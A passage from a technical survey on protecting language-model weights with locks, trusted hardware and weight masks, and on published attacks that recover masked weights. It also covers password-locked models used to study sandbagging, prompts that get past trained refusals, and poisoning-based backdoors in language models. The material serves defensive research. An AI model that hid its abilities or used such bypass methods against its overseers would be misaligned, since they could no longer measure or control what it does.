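SLIP doesn't use a weight mask. Like LoREnc, it applies the singular value decomposition to important weight matrices and removes the strongest pieces. A trusted party keeps these, and the customer's device gets the remainder, W̃, without any disguise. The trusted party can be the owner's own server instead of a TEE. For each protected layer, the calculation runs as follows:

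1. The trusted party adds a new random mask s to the input x, modulo a large prime, and sends the sum to the device.
2. The device multiplies it by W̃ and returns the result.
3. The trusted party subtracts sW̃, which it computed in advance, and adds the contribution of the secret pieces.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that this exchange doesn't leak the secret pieces. Everything the device receives between the input and the final output is uniformly random, so a program that knew nothing about the secret pieces could have produced the same messages. The proof doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard, and it covers an attacker who owns the device and follows the rules but records everything.

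An attacker might also return wrong answers on purpose and watch how the final output changes. To catch this, the trusted party prepares random checks for each layer. A wrong answer passes one check with probability 1/p, where p is the prime modulus. With four checks per layer, 32 layers and a modulus near 2³¹, a wrong answer would go undetected with probability at most about 2⁻¹¹⁹.

The 2024 version of SLIP has a gap that this proof doesn't cover. It protects only selected layers and sends a protected layer's output to the device unmasked if the next layer is unprotected. If the previous layer is also unprotected, the device has both the protected layer's input and its output, which allows the linear-equation attack that Refael and colleagues themselves describe. The 2025 protocol avoids this by keeping all intermediate results masked.

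SLIP is also less efficient than it seems. The trusted party can use each mask only once, so it must compute a new sW̃ for every multiplication it sends to the device. Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the trusted party does no more than about 10% of the work, but they count only the trusted party's work during the exchange. A server could prepare the masks when demand is low, but it would still do about as much multiplication as if it ran the protected layers itself. If the trusted party is a remote server, the device also has to wait for it at every layer. With 32 layers and a network delay of 20 milliseconds per exchange, this would add 0.64 seconds per token.

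The proof also doesn't cover what an attacker can do with W̃ itself. Jain and colleagues assume that the split is *safe*, meaning that an attacker who has W̃ and can query the full model can't build a noticeably better surrogate than someone who can only query the full model. Comparing against black-box access is a sensible standard, but Refael and colleagues only hypothesize that every language model has a safe split. They found that removing fewer than ten pieces from one type of matrix in a single block could raise perplexity from about 10 to thousands. They also fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2, a small language model, and report limited recovery, particularly when the trusted party kept more of the model.

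These tests measure practical unusability and don't establish safety. An attacker who fine-tunes W̃ on the full model's answers starts with nearly all of the full model's weights, while an attacker who can only query the full model has to start from a different one. Judging safety requires comparing the surrogates these two attackers could build with the same number of queries.

### What Amulet claims

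Mao and colleagues also consider an attacker who owns the device, controls everything except the TEE, and can submit any number of inputs. Their system, Amulet, disguises the whole model once inside the TEE and stores the result in ordinary memory. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the complete disguised model, and the TEE recovers the answer. Each request therefore uses the TEE only twice, however many layers the model has.

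For the linear layers, Amulet multiplies matrices by secret random matrices on both sides. For example, if the input becomes PXQ and the weights become Q⁻¹WT, their product is PXWT because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. Non-linear functions don't allow this cancellation, so Amulet packs their inputs into larger matrices, shuffles them, and extracts the results afterwards.

Mao and colleagues tested models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2 and found that models protected with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones. They claim to have an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights. As with SLIP, the claim doesn't cover attacks that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

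Even if the proof is right, hiding the original weights doesn't necessarily stop someone from using the model. The disguised model in ordinary memory is complete, so an attacker only needs to know how to prepare inputs for it and read its outputs. Q has to stay the same between requests because it must match the stored weights. A device owner can therefore submit chosen inputs, watch what comes out of the TEE, and try to work out how to disguise new ones. If they could do that and also decode the model's outputs, they could run the model without the TEE.

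## Which attacker each kind of lock can stop

Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker owns the machine, while Khan assumes that the attacker can only send prompts. Much of the disagreement over whether to aim for practical unusability or cryptographic security comes from differences like this, because a lock that stops one attacker may be useless against another. Which attackers a lock can stop also depends on whether the program only checks the key or needs it to run the model.

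### Keys that are checked and keys that are needed

A login page can check a password without storing it. The page can store the password's *hash*, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and compare that with the hash of whatever the user types. Cryptographers call this kind of check a *point function*, which outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for every other.

Virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for programs in general, but it can work for point functions. *On obfuscating point functions* (Wee, 2005) shows how, assuming that a certain kind of function is very hard to reverse. Someone who sees the stored hash can then do little better than try likely passwords one at a time, which is called a dictionary attack. This protects a random 128-bit key but not an ordinary word, because an attacker making a billion guesses a second can try 100,000 words in a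 ten-thousandth of a second.

An attacker who wants the model may not need the key. The program contains an instruction such as "if the hash matches, run the model", and anyone who controls the program can delete the condition. The hash still hides the key, but the weights are stored next to it in readable form.

Nobody can skip a decryption key in this way, because without it the program has no weights to compute with. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes a *digital locker*, which returns a stored message if it receives the right key. The message could be a model, or the AES key to a model file. Learning anything about the message takes as much work as searching through all the possible keys, so the locker is weak only if people can guess the key.

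The two kinds of key differ in what an attacker would have after deleting every check from the program. An encrypted file would still look like random numbers, while a file locked with NNSplitter would still contain all but 275 of the original weights. The attacker would need the NNSplitter key to recover the exact original, but may not need it to get a working model.

A key can also seem necessary when it isn't, because of what Yan calls key absorption. In the version of SpanKey that multiplies the network's internal values, accuracy on small colour photographs stayed between 82% and 90% whether the key was right, wrong or missing.

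A key offers little protection against an attacker who owns the device, even if the program needs the key. Designers of *white-box cryptography* tried to write ciphers such as AES so that a machine's owner could run them but not extract the key. According to *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008), the practical versions had no security proofs, and other researchers broke them. A perfect version would hide the key, but the owner could still copy the decrypted weights from memory.

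### K-OTG against each attacker

To an attacker who can only send prompts, K-OTG gives the same outputs as an ordinary permission check. The scrambler is only a backup in case an unauthorized request gets past the refusal. The same server still has to run the scrambler, and Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the *hook*, the code that applies the transform.

The scrambler's secret doesn't seem to protect anything from this attacker. Even if the secret leaked and the attacker could calculate the transform for every request, they couldn't apply it, because they can't read or change the hidden states inside the server. They would need a valid key or role, and the scrambler doesn't make either harder to guess. In the version that looks for a key in the prompt, the owner has to choose a long random key and limit the number of guesses, as with any password.

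An attacker who has the model's files can run the model with their own software and leave out the hook, so the lock doesn't protect against them. Khan recognizes this and treats theft of the adapter and removal of the hook as operational matters that the owner must prevent by other means.

The thief has the base model and the adapter. The base models in Khan's tests are already public, so only the adapter is worth stealing. It was trained to refuse when the prompt has no key, so the thief has a model with a password trained into it. A thief who also copied the program that searches prompts for keys has the keys as well, because that program compares the prompt with stored copies of them.

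An attacker who owns the device violates another of Khan's assumptions, that the server secret stays protected. If K-OTG ran on a customer's machine, the secret would have to be there too, since the program uses it to generate the transform. The customer wouldn't need to find the secret, because they have a valid key and the program computes the correct hidden states for them. They could copy the model from memory while it runs.

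### Passwords in the prompt

A model with a password trained into it needs no special code when it runs. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains models to respond only when the prompt contains certain "wake words". All of its locked models answered every question when the prompt included the wake words, and most answered close to 0% without them. The method also worked on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Customers of that service never get the weights, so they can't encrypt or rearrange them, which leaves a password in the prompt as one of the few locks they can install.

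The model still only checks the password, as it would any key. The password contains no mathematics or Spanish, so whatever the model can do with it must already be in the weights. The check is now spread through the network instead of written in one line of code, which makes it harder to delete cleanly, but a little more training might remove it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* for a different purpose, which was to find out whether safety testers could uncover a model's hidden abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

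A little fine-tuning usually unlocked the model. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one locked subject also tended to unlock others, even when they had different passwords. Rewarding the model's correct answers often unlocked it without any good examples, as long as it sometimes answered correctly.

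Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some very small models from the start of training, to see whether the earlier locks had failed because the owner added them late. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found something similar in a much larger model, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fully restored the performance of all their password-locked versions of this model by training on a single correct answer to a question from the locked task. Training on tasks that weren't locked didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found such training ineffective, so an attacker probably needs at least one good example from something the owner locked. Such an example is easy to get if the owner locked school mathematics, but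 could be hard to get for unpublished research.

Fine-tuning doesn't always succeed. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two password-locked Mistral models reached average accuracies of only 18% to 39% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the results varied a lot between attempts, and an attacker can keep the best one.

The same models did much better without any fine-tuning when the prompt included five worked examples, and their accuracy rose to 58% and 51%. This is worse for the owner, because an attacker who can only send prompts can use worked examples too.

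In tests by He and colleagues, prompts designed to get around password locks succeeded in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model, the locked subject and the attack. They counted any reply without a refusal phrase such as "sorry" as a success, so some successes may have been wrong answers. They adapted their method from Greenblatt and colleagues, who had made no special effort to resist such prompts. Password locks may therefore be able to do better, but an owner shouldn't assume that a model which refuses ordinary questions will also refuse cleverly worded ones.

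### Locket: no shared secret

He and colleagues avoid these passwords in their own system, Locket. A chatbot company already knows which customer has logged in and what they have paid for. For each premium feature, the company trains an adapter that makes the model refuse to provide it. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every feature they haven't bought, which takes about a second. Each adapter is less than 2% of the model's size.

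To make the refusals hard to get around, the training program looks for small changes to the model's internal values that would make it answer, then trains the adapter to refuse despite them. When He and colleagues attached several adapters at once, the model began to refuse everything, so they limited the adapters' combined strength in each layer.

When one feature was locked at a time, at most 5% of attacks succeeded. In the strongest of these attacks, the attacker had a copy of the locked model to practise on, which is a demanding test for a lock that only has to withstand prompts. He and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of attack might do better.

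In Locket, the model also recognizes when a question involves a locked feature, which a permission check can't do alone. The check can show that a customer hasn't paid for mathematics, but not that a question is mathematical. A separate filter could do the same job. He et al. object that filters would have to cover a huge number of feature combinations. This isn't very convincing, because the server could run one filter per feature, just as it attaches one adapter per feature.

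Locket, by He and colleagues, claims no protection against someone who has the files. The base model isn't locked, and the adapters only remove abilities, so a thief can leave the adapters off. In this respect Locket is weaker than a password lock, which requires the thief to do some training.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a separate system that is also called Locket but uses a secret key. A valid key selects an adapter that can reveal private data, and any other request gets a safer one. This lock reduces the leak of private data but doesn't stop it completely. In one test, an attacker without a valid key had to pick the right person's name from a list of 50 and was right between 3.6% and 16.1% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

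### Where a trained model can keep a key

The password locks above were all trained from examples, and a proof from October 2026 shows a limit on what this kind of training can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Someone plants the rule by adding training examples, some with the trigger and some without. Kaneko asks whether this can produce a rule that a defender can't work out even by inspecting the model, just as an outsider can't forge a signature.

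If a rule for recognizing triggers is too hard to learn from labelled examples, nobody can plant it in a model by training on labelled examples. The training procedure takes such examples and produces a model that recognizes new triggers. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes them about as well.

Kaneko then considers adding a secret key and proves his *key-localization* proposition. A *self-contained* model computes everything from its weights and its input, without calling an outside server, so the key must be in one of the two. If it is in the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels of the training examples, and the first argument applies.

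One experiment compared the two kinds of rule on lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, four language models learned the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with as many examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither the models nor the defender did better than chance on the hard rule.

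Some of the result carries over to locks, with the roles swapped. The owner plants the rule, and the person trying to unlock the model is in the defender's position.

- **A key in the input.** Kaneko's defender sees everything that goes into the model, including the key. A device-owning attacker does too, but a file-holding attacker has never seen the model run with the key, so this half of the proposition doesn't apply to them.
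- **A key in the weights.** The defender also needs labelled examples of real triggers. A thief who has never seen a valid password has none, and one who has seen it doesn't need to learn anything. The proposition therefore doesn't show that a thief can extract a password from the weights.
- **Keys that can't be forged.** An owner might want to give each customer a different signed token and train the model to recognize valid signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, training on labelled examples can't produce this ability. The owner has to build the check directly into the weights or keep it outside the model.

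A lack of examples may not protect a password for long. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model's weights for likely triggers, using the model's own responses as labels. This recovered rules that required up to eight secret phrases, but usually failed with ten. The search relied on knowing the exact reply a trigger produces. A lock's password doesn't produce one fixed reply, so it might be harder to find.

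The proposition also covers only recovering the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from removing the behaviour. Someone fine-tuning a password-locked model doesn't need to know the password. Even an unforgeable check built into the weights would be a poor lock if a few training examples could make the model ignore it.

The proposition doesn't cover encrypted files or most of the locks built into stored weights, because their owners change the weights directly. The keys to these files and locks can stay hidden from a thief because the file doesn't contain them.

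### The customer who shares

Every lock has to let someone use the model, such as a customer, and no lock on the file can stop that person from passing on at least some of what they get.

The key is the easiest thing for a customer to share. A password fits in a message, and El Feghali and colleagues' key for rearranging the weights takes only a few kilobytes. Anyone who has the public file can unlock it with the shared key. If the program puts the unlocked weights in ordinary memory, as CryptoTensors does, the customer can also share those, and whoever gets them won't need a key.

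Trusted hardware can make it harder for a customer to pass on the key or weights. If the key goes only to an attested chip and never leaves it, the customer has neither to pass on unless they break the chip, though they can still let other people use their machine.

He and colleagues say that Locket prevents credential sharing because it has no secret credential. But customers still have to log in, and they can share an account as easily as a password. With accounts, though, the company can notice unusual activity and limit or close the account, because it runs the model. The protection therefore comes from the server, not the adapters.

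Customers can also share the model's answers. Khan makes no claim about customers who use a valid key to collect outputs and train a copy of the model on them, but suggests query limits, watermarks and usage policies for this case. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* found that, in the system that protects private data, larger models tended to leak more to an attacker with a valid key. An owner could give each customer a slightly different copy of the model to help trace a leak, but other people would already have the leaked copy by then.

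### Locks and attackers compared

In the table, "proved" includes proofs that rest on a stated assumption, such as the security of AES. "Tested" means the evidence is experimental, whether or not the lock did well. "Assumed" means the protection depends on something outside the lock, such as a working permission check or a secure chip. The last column covers sharing the key or the weights but not the model's answers, which customers can always share.

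| Lock | Prompt-only attacker | File-holding attacker | Device-owning attacker | Customer who shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-OTG | Tested, with ordinary prompts only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Password trained into the model | Tested, often fails | Tested, usually fails | Absent | Absent |
| Locket (He and colleagues) | Tested, at most 5% of attacks succeeded | Absent | Absent | Assumed, through control of accounts |
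| Altered weights, key in ordinary memory (CoreLocker, Tiered Language Models) | Assumed, through the server's permission check | Tested | Absent | Absent |
| Altered weights, key in a TEE (NNSplitter, LoREnc) | Assumed, through the server's permission check | Tested | Hardware assumed, exposed weights tested | Assumed, through the hardware |
| Encrypted file, decrypted into ordinary memory (CryptoTensors) | Assumed, through the server's permission check | Proved, if the whole file is encrypted | Absent | Absent |
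| Encrypted file, decrypted only in a TEE | Assumed, through the server's permission check | Proved, if the whole file is encrypted | Assumed, through the hardware | Assumed, through the hardware |
| SLIP, 2025 protocol | Assumed, through the server's permission check | Tested | Exchange proved, safe split assumed | Assumed, through the trusted party |

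## Whether unproved locks survive attackers who know the design

"Tested" in the table above covers only attacks that somebody has tried, usually the lock's designer. Other researchers have since attacked several unproved locks, knowing everything about the design except the key. Most of these locks were structured weight masks, which a TEE can remove with little computation. The attacks recovered weights, keys or working surrogates by finding what each mask left visible, not by searching through the possible keys.

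### Why a huge number of keys isn't enough

There are 100! ways to order 100 scrambled units, or about 2⁵²⁵. An AES key of the usual length has only 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a secret permutation might seem far safer than AES if judged only by the number of possible keys.

That comparison only makes sense if an attacker has to guess the whole order at once. Many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each scrambled unit still resembles its counterpart in the public model. An attacker can compare each of the 100 scrambled units with each of the 100 public ones, which takes 10,000 comparisons, and then look for the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, finds the best pairing of n units in roughly n³ steps. For 100 units, that is around a million steps,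 which takes a laptop well under a second.

Changing the size of the units doesn't help much either. For example, a public weight matrix might have two columns, (4, 1) and (1, 4), each holding the weights behind one output. Fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 3.9). The owner then doubles the first, triples the second and swaps them, so an attacker sees (3.3, 11.7) and (8.2, 1.8). *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two columns point in the same direction, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The column (3.3, 11.7) has a similarity of more than 0.999 to (1, 4) and about 0.5 to (4, 1), so the attacker can easily tell that it came from (1, 4).

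### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang, Dong and colleagues built ArrowMatch, an attack on this weakness, and presented it in *Game of Arrows* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Their attacker owns the device, can read the masked weights on the GPU, and has the public model that the protected model's owner fine-tuned. ArrowMatch pairs up the columns by direction, then uses answers from the protected model to work out their lengths.

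The attack was tested on five masking schemes, using four language models and seven datasets. It recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy, and the attacker's surrogate models were about as accurate as if the original models had had no protection. The schemes relied mainly on shuffling and scaling columns, which don't change a column's direction.

To hide the directions, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak. It replaces each column of weights wᵢ with

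pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then shuffles the columns. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ are secret and differ from column to column, but every column in the matrix gets some multiple of the same secret direction v. That makes the mask cheap to remove, since the TEE only has to multiply the input by v.

Wang and colleagues report that the new mask resisted the ArrowMatch attack 6.5 times better than the best earlier defence, and that it increased the distance between the masked and public directions more than 900-fold.

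They also offered a theoretical argument, based on *Learning with Errors* (LWE), a problem that many modern ciphers rely on. An LWE problem is a set of equations in some secret numbers, with random coefficients and a small random error added to each result, all in modular arithmetic. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations by ordinary algebra. With them, no efficient method is known. ArrowCloak's designers pointed out that

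public weights = masked weights × secret matrix + fine-tuning difference

which looks like LWE if the fine-tuning difference plays the part of the errors.

### A proof that ran the wrong way

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, from August 2026, explains why ArrowCloak's resemblance to LWE doesn't make it secure. A security proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, as the ElGamal proof does for its own hard problem. Rewriting ArrowCloak as an LWE problem shows at most the reverse, that anyone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, because a hard problem can have easy special cases.

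The rewriting has mistakes of its own. LWE uses whole numbers, so the rewriting multiplies all the fractions by a constant and rounds them. With a constant of 100, the product 0.2 × 0.3 becomes 20 × 30 = 600 on one side of the equation, while its value, 0.06, becomes 6 on the other. The sides no longer match, and using remainders doesn't fix this. The coefficients and errors in LWE must also be independent of each other, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights.

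To support the LWE argument, ArrowCloak's designers checked that the fine-tuning differences followed a bell curve. When other researchers repeated the check, all 73 protected layers of a BERT language model passed, but none of the 128 layers in either of two image generators did. Passing did not protect BERT, because the attack described next recovered its hidden order completely.

### How ArrowCloak's mask gave itself away

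A lock can be strong even if the argument for it is wrong, so the researchers developed an attack called ArrowRevelio to test this one. The attacker has the public model and the masked weights, and doesn't need to query the protected model or collect training data.

The weakness is the shared direction v. Suppose the columns in the earlier example have a third entry, and the mask affects only that one. The attacker might see (3.3, 11.7, 60) and (8.2, 1.8, 90). Both columns now point almost straight along the third axis. Their directions are therefore little help in tracing where they came from, but the shared lean reveals where the mask is. An attacker who ignores the third entry is left with (3.3, 11.7) and (8.2, 1.8), and can match them as before.

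In a real matrix, v doesn't line up with any one entry, but the singular value decomposition can find it because it picks out the matrix's strongest direction. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the mask stands out more clearly as the matrix gets wider. In every layer the researchers measured across three models, their estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction.

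Once v is gone, the matching problem is easy again. Each column then has only two unknowns, its scale and its multiple of v, and an attacker can estimate both by comparing the column with the public one.

ArrowRevelio recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden order across six models. The reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'. The whole attack took less than 12 seconds on BERT. The reconstructed image generators matched their originals less closely. One still produced the right emoji, but with different accessories and backgrounds.

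### Collapse: one weakness in many masks

ArrowRevelio was designed for ArrowCloak. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues went further in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, and looked for a weakness that many schemes share. (This is a different team from the one that designed NNSplitter, which is among the schemes they attacked.) They show that the masks in seven published schemes are all special cases of

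(W + S + L) D Π

where S changes a few scattered weights, L is a low-rank matrix, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Combining these masks in another order, or using one several times, gives nothing new, because the result can always be rewritten in the same form.

They call this formula the family's "security boundary", meaning its most general member. The term doesn't imply that anyone has proved the formula secure, and none of the four masks hides a column's direction. Shuffling and scaling don't change the direction. A sparse mask alters too few entries to change it much, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions, so the rest of the column stays visible.

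Their attack, Collapse, requires somewhat more than ArrowRevelio does. The attacker records several copies of the weights, each masked differently, knows which public model the owner started from, and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training set. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's surrogates over ten combinations of model and task.

| Protection | Masks used | Surrogate accuracy |
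|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.11% |
| LoRO | Low-rank | 90.63% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 90.59% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse | 90.54% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank, scaling, shuffling | 90.33% |
| All four masks together | Low-rank, sparse, scaling, shuffling | 89.97% |
| Attacker can't see the weights at all | – | 62.51% |

The last row gives the black-box reference for this experiment, an attacker who fine-tunes the public model on the same few examples. Against the existing schemes, Collapse did 1.45 times as well as this reference, compared with 1.46 times for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. The masks therefore offered almost no protection. Even using all four together lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

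A designer who tried only a less careful attack could have mistakenly reported a strong lock. When Zhou and colleagues started from the masked weights without undoing the masks, accuracy averaged only about 40%, worse than ignoring those weights altogether.

The researchers ran each combination in the table only once, and they reproduced only the weight transformation from each scheme, not the complete system around it. They tested only classification tasks, and the largest model had 1.5 billion weights. But the gap between 62% and 90% is much too large to be an accident of a single run, and the explanation doesn't depend on the models being small.

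### Ten noise vectors for every request

Some systems hide the data that the TEE sends to the GPU with mixtures of a few stored random vectors, to avoid generating new noise for every request. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, from February 2026, shows that this shortcut leaks a lot of information.

Suppose the noise added to (x, y) is always some multiple of (1, 2). An observer who sees (x + a, y + 2a) doesn't know a, but can double the first number and subtract the second. The noise cancels, whatever its size, and leaves 2x − y. With ten stored vectors, the noise is always a combination of the same ten directions. In the layer of Llama 3 that the researchers attacked, each hidden vector has 14,336 entries, so more than 14,000 independent combinations of those entries contain no noise.

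The main target was a design based on TransLinkGuard, which hides the weights by shuffling them. The attacker owns the device, knows the protocol and can choose what goes into the TEE's masking step. Once the noise is cancelled, the attacker can see where each entry ends up, which reveals the secret order and then the weights. Recovering the secrets of one layer of the eight-billion-weight model took about six minutes, and the researchers report that the attack also works at the scale of a model with 405 billion weights. They ran it on a simulation of the protocol, not on a finished product.

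This attack works without a public relative of the model. The observer also doesn't need to know how many vectors are stored, because they can collect outputs until new ones stop adding directions. Using a random selection of the stored vectors for each request doesn't help the defender, since the noise stays in the same small space.

The shortcut also weakens a defence against tampering. Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with known answers into the work they send to the GPU, to catch a GPU that returns wrong results. If the TEE builds all its test inputs from ten stored vectors, an attacker can learn to recognize the test inputs, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

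Generating new noise for every request would fix this, but it is slow. In the researchers' benchmark on a real Intel TEE, the first token for a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds with fresh noise and 3.61 seconds with stored noise. Storing more vectors would be faster than generating fresh noise, but a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most about 56 per layer, and an attacker would only have to observe a few more requests.

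### TaylorMLP and HPNN

TaylorMLP, from 2024, replaces weights rather than masking them. For part of each layer, the owner publishes the coefficients of a *Taylor series*, which expresses a function as a sum of powers. Users can compute the same outputs from these coefficients, only more slowly, and the original weights are supposed to stay hidden.

The difficulty is that the coefficients are made out of the weights. For a very simple network that computes v·eʷˣ, the series starts

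v + vwx + ½vw²x² + …

Someone who has the first two coefficients, v and vw, can divide the second by the first to get w. TaylorMLP's formulas involve many more weights at once, and its designers assumed they would be too hard to invert. In 2025, Yang and colleagues inverted them and recovered the original weights from a single released copy. Anyone with the recovered weights can run the model at full speed, which removes the difference between its free and authorized versions.

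HPNN ties a published model to a particular kind of chip. The chip holds a secret key, and each bit of the key determines whether the chip flips the sign of the input to certain neurons. The model is trained with these flips in place, so it works badly on any other hardware. Researchers later inferred the key from the outputs of a working device.

A common type of neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input is 3, the neuron outputs 3 with one value of the key bit and 0 with the other. The attacker can calculate the input from the published weights and see which value of the bit fits the device's behaviour. A deep network mixes the effects of many neurons, which makes this harder. But if an attacker can separate those effects, finding a 100-bit key takes about 200 tests instead of 2¹⁰⁰, because they can test each bit on its own, just as they can undo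 a permutation one unit at a time.

### Changing the keys more often

Several of the masking schemes replace their masks regularly to counter an attacker who gathers a lot of information. This can help the attacker when the masks hide only part of a matrix, although regular replacement is good practice with ciphers because it limits what a single leaked key can unlock.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that frequent key changes can make a model easier to steal. Suppose a column of weights is (5, 2, 7). If one mask hides the first entry and the next hides the second, an attacker who records both masked copies sees (?, 2, 7) and (5, ?, 7) and can fill in the whole column. Low-rank masks hide directions instead of single entries, but the same principle applies. Collapse uses four differently masked copies to remove the low-rank part. A full random mask in modular arithmetic doesn't have this problem,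 however many copies the attacker records.

In the main experiments, the sparse mask stayed the same while the other three changed. Zhou and colleagues describe how to extend the attack to a scheme that changes all four, and argue that it would succeed, but they report no measurements for that case. Keeping the masks fixed wouldn't protect ArrowCloak, because ArrowRevelio needs only one copy.

### Making the mask stronger

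Another response is to give ArrowCloak more than one mask direction. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tests this on a BERT model that labels sentences as positive or negative and whose weight-matrix columns have 768 entries. The table's last column compares the work the TEE does to remove the mask with the work of doing all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Hidden order recovered | Same answer as the original | TEE's work |
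|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The hidden order never becomes safe, because even with 512 mask directions the attacker can still compare the other 256. Adding mask directions does better protect the weights. Within the masked directions, the attacker can't tell the weights from the mask, and with 512 of them, the reconstructed model does no better than random guessing. But with that many, the TEE might as well do the multiplications itself instead of sending them to the GPU.

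Even the intermediate rows may make the lock look stronger than it is, because ArrowRevelio uses no training data. An attacker who had some could fine-tune the reconstructed model to repair part of the damage.

### New masks from the Collapse team

Zhou and colleagues propose a slightly faster defence, which mixes columns together so that no masked column points in the same direction as an original one. For example, the TEE could replace the columns a and b with a + 3b and 2a + 7b. It can then easily recover a by subtracting three times the second from seven times the first. The defence also mixes the rows in a similar way and adds the older masks. Protecting one block of BERT this way took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

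Against Collapse, the new masks brought the surrogates' average accuracy down to 62.2%, about the same as the black-box reference, but results varied considerably. On one task, a small Qwen model reached 66.9% when the reference was 51.2%, so the masked weights may still have helped the attacker. On other tasks, the masked weights made the surrogate worse than the reference. A sensible attacker would ignore them there, and counting those results as equal to the reference raises the average from 1.00 to about 1.06 times the reference.

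The bigger limitation is that Collapse looks for the directions of single columns, which the new masks are designed to remove. Zhou and colleagues used the attack unchanged, leave attacks designed for the new masks to future work, and state that they don't claim universal security. Such an attack might start from the fact that each mixed column combines just two originals, and 768 columns can form only 294,528 pairs. Mixing the rows too would complicate the search, perhaps enough to prevent it, but a test against the old attack can't show whether it is enough.

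### What to conclude from published breaks

We can't estimate from these cases what fraction of unproved locks would fail. Failed attacks usually don't lead to a publishable paper, and attackers choose targets that look breakable. A lock with no published break may have resisted several skilled attempts, or nobody may have tried to break it.

The record is better evidence about how far to trust a designer's own tests. ArrowCloak's designers had just invented the best attack on this kind of mask, ArrowMatch, and their defence stopped it. Within a year, other researchers broke the defence by looking at something ArrowMatch did not use. The Collapse team's new masks are now in the same position as ArrowCloak when it came out.

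Most of these failures also share a cause. The TEE has to remove a mask with little computation, so designers give the mask a simple structure or reuse parts of it, and the same pattern then appears in thousands of columns or requests. Still, a mask that takes little computation to remove need not fail. Braverman and Newman's trapdoored matrices also have a simple structure, but they come with the kind of proof that ArrowCloak's designers wanted and didn't have.

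### Models with no public relative

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all compare the masked weights with the public model that the owner fine-tuned, and the comparison fails without that model. When the researchers instead gave ArrowRevelio a GPT-2 model with the same architecture but from a separate training run, it recovered only 0.09% of the hidden order, and the reconstructed model was right 51.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. A company that trains its own model from scratch and never releases an earlier version is therefore much less exposed to these three attacks.

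An owner who starts from a public model can't rely on keeping its identity secret. An attacker can try each public model with the right dimensions and use the similarity scores to identify the right one. In the GPT-2 test, the true starting point scored 0.80 and the unrelated model scored 0.01.

Having no public relative isn't a complete defence either. The attacks on reused noise and TaylorMLP don't use one. Collapse removes the low-rank masks by comparing copies with one another, and needs the public model only in its last stage, to put the columns in order and correct their lengths. LoRO neither shuffles nor scales its columns, so removing the masks might be enough to expose a LoRO model's weights.

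The same question applies to locks that nobody in these studies attacked. LoREnc withholds the strongest directions of each weight matrix, but if the owner fine-tuned a public model, the public model probably contains a close approximation of those directions. Tiered Language Models are less exposed, because an attacker has no public copy of the keyed arrangement to match against and would have to find the swaps another way.

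## How to measure and state a claim of practical protection

An owner who can't prove that a lock is secure needs to measure and state how good a surrogate an attacker could build within a realistic budget. Designers usually report how badly the model works without the key. For example, K-OTG reports a perplexity of about a million, and a network locked with NNSplitter has 10% accuracy. These figures describe the model before an attacker tries to improve it, which could go on for weeks.

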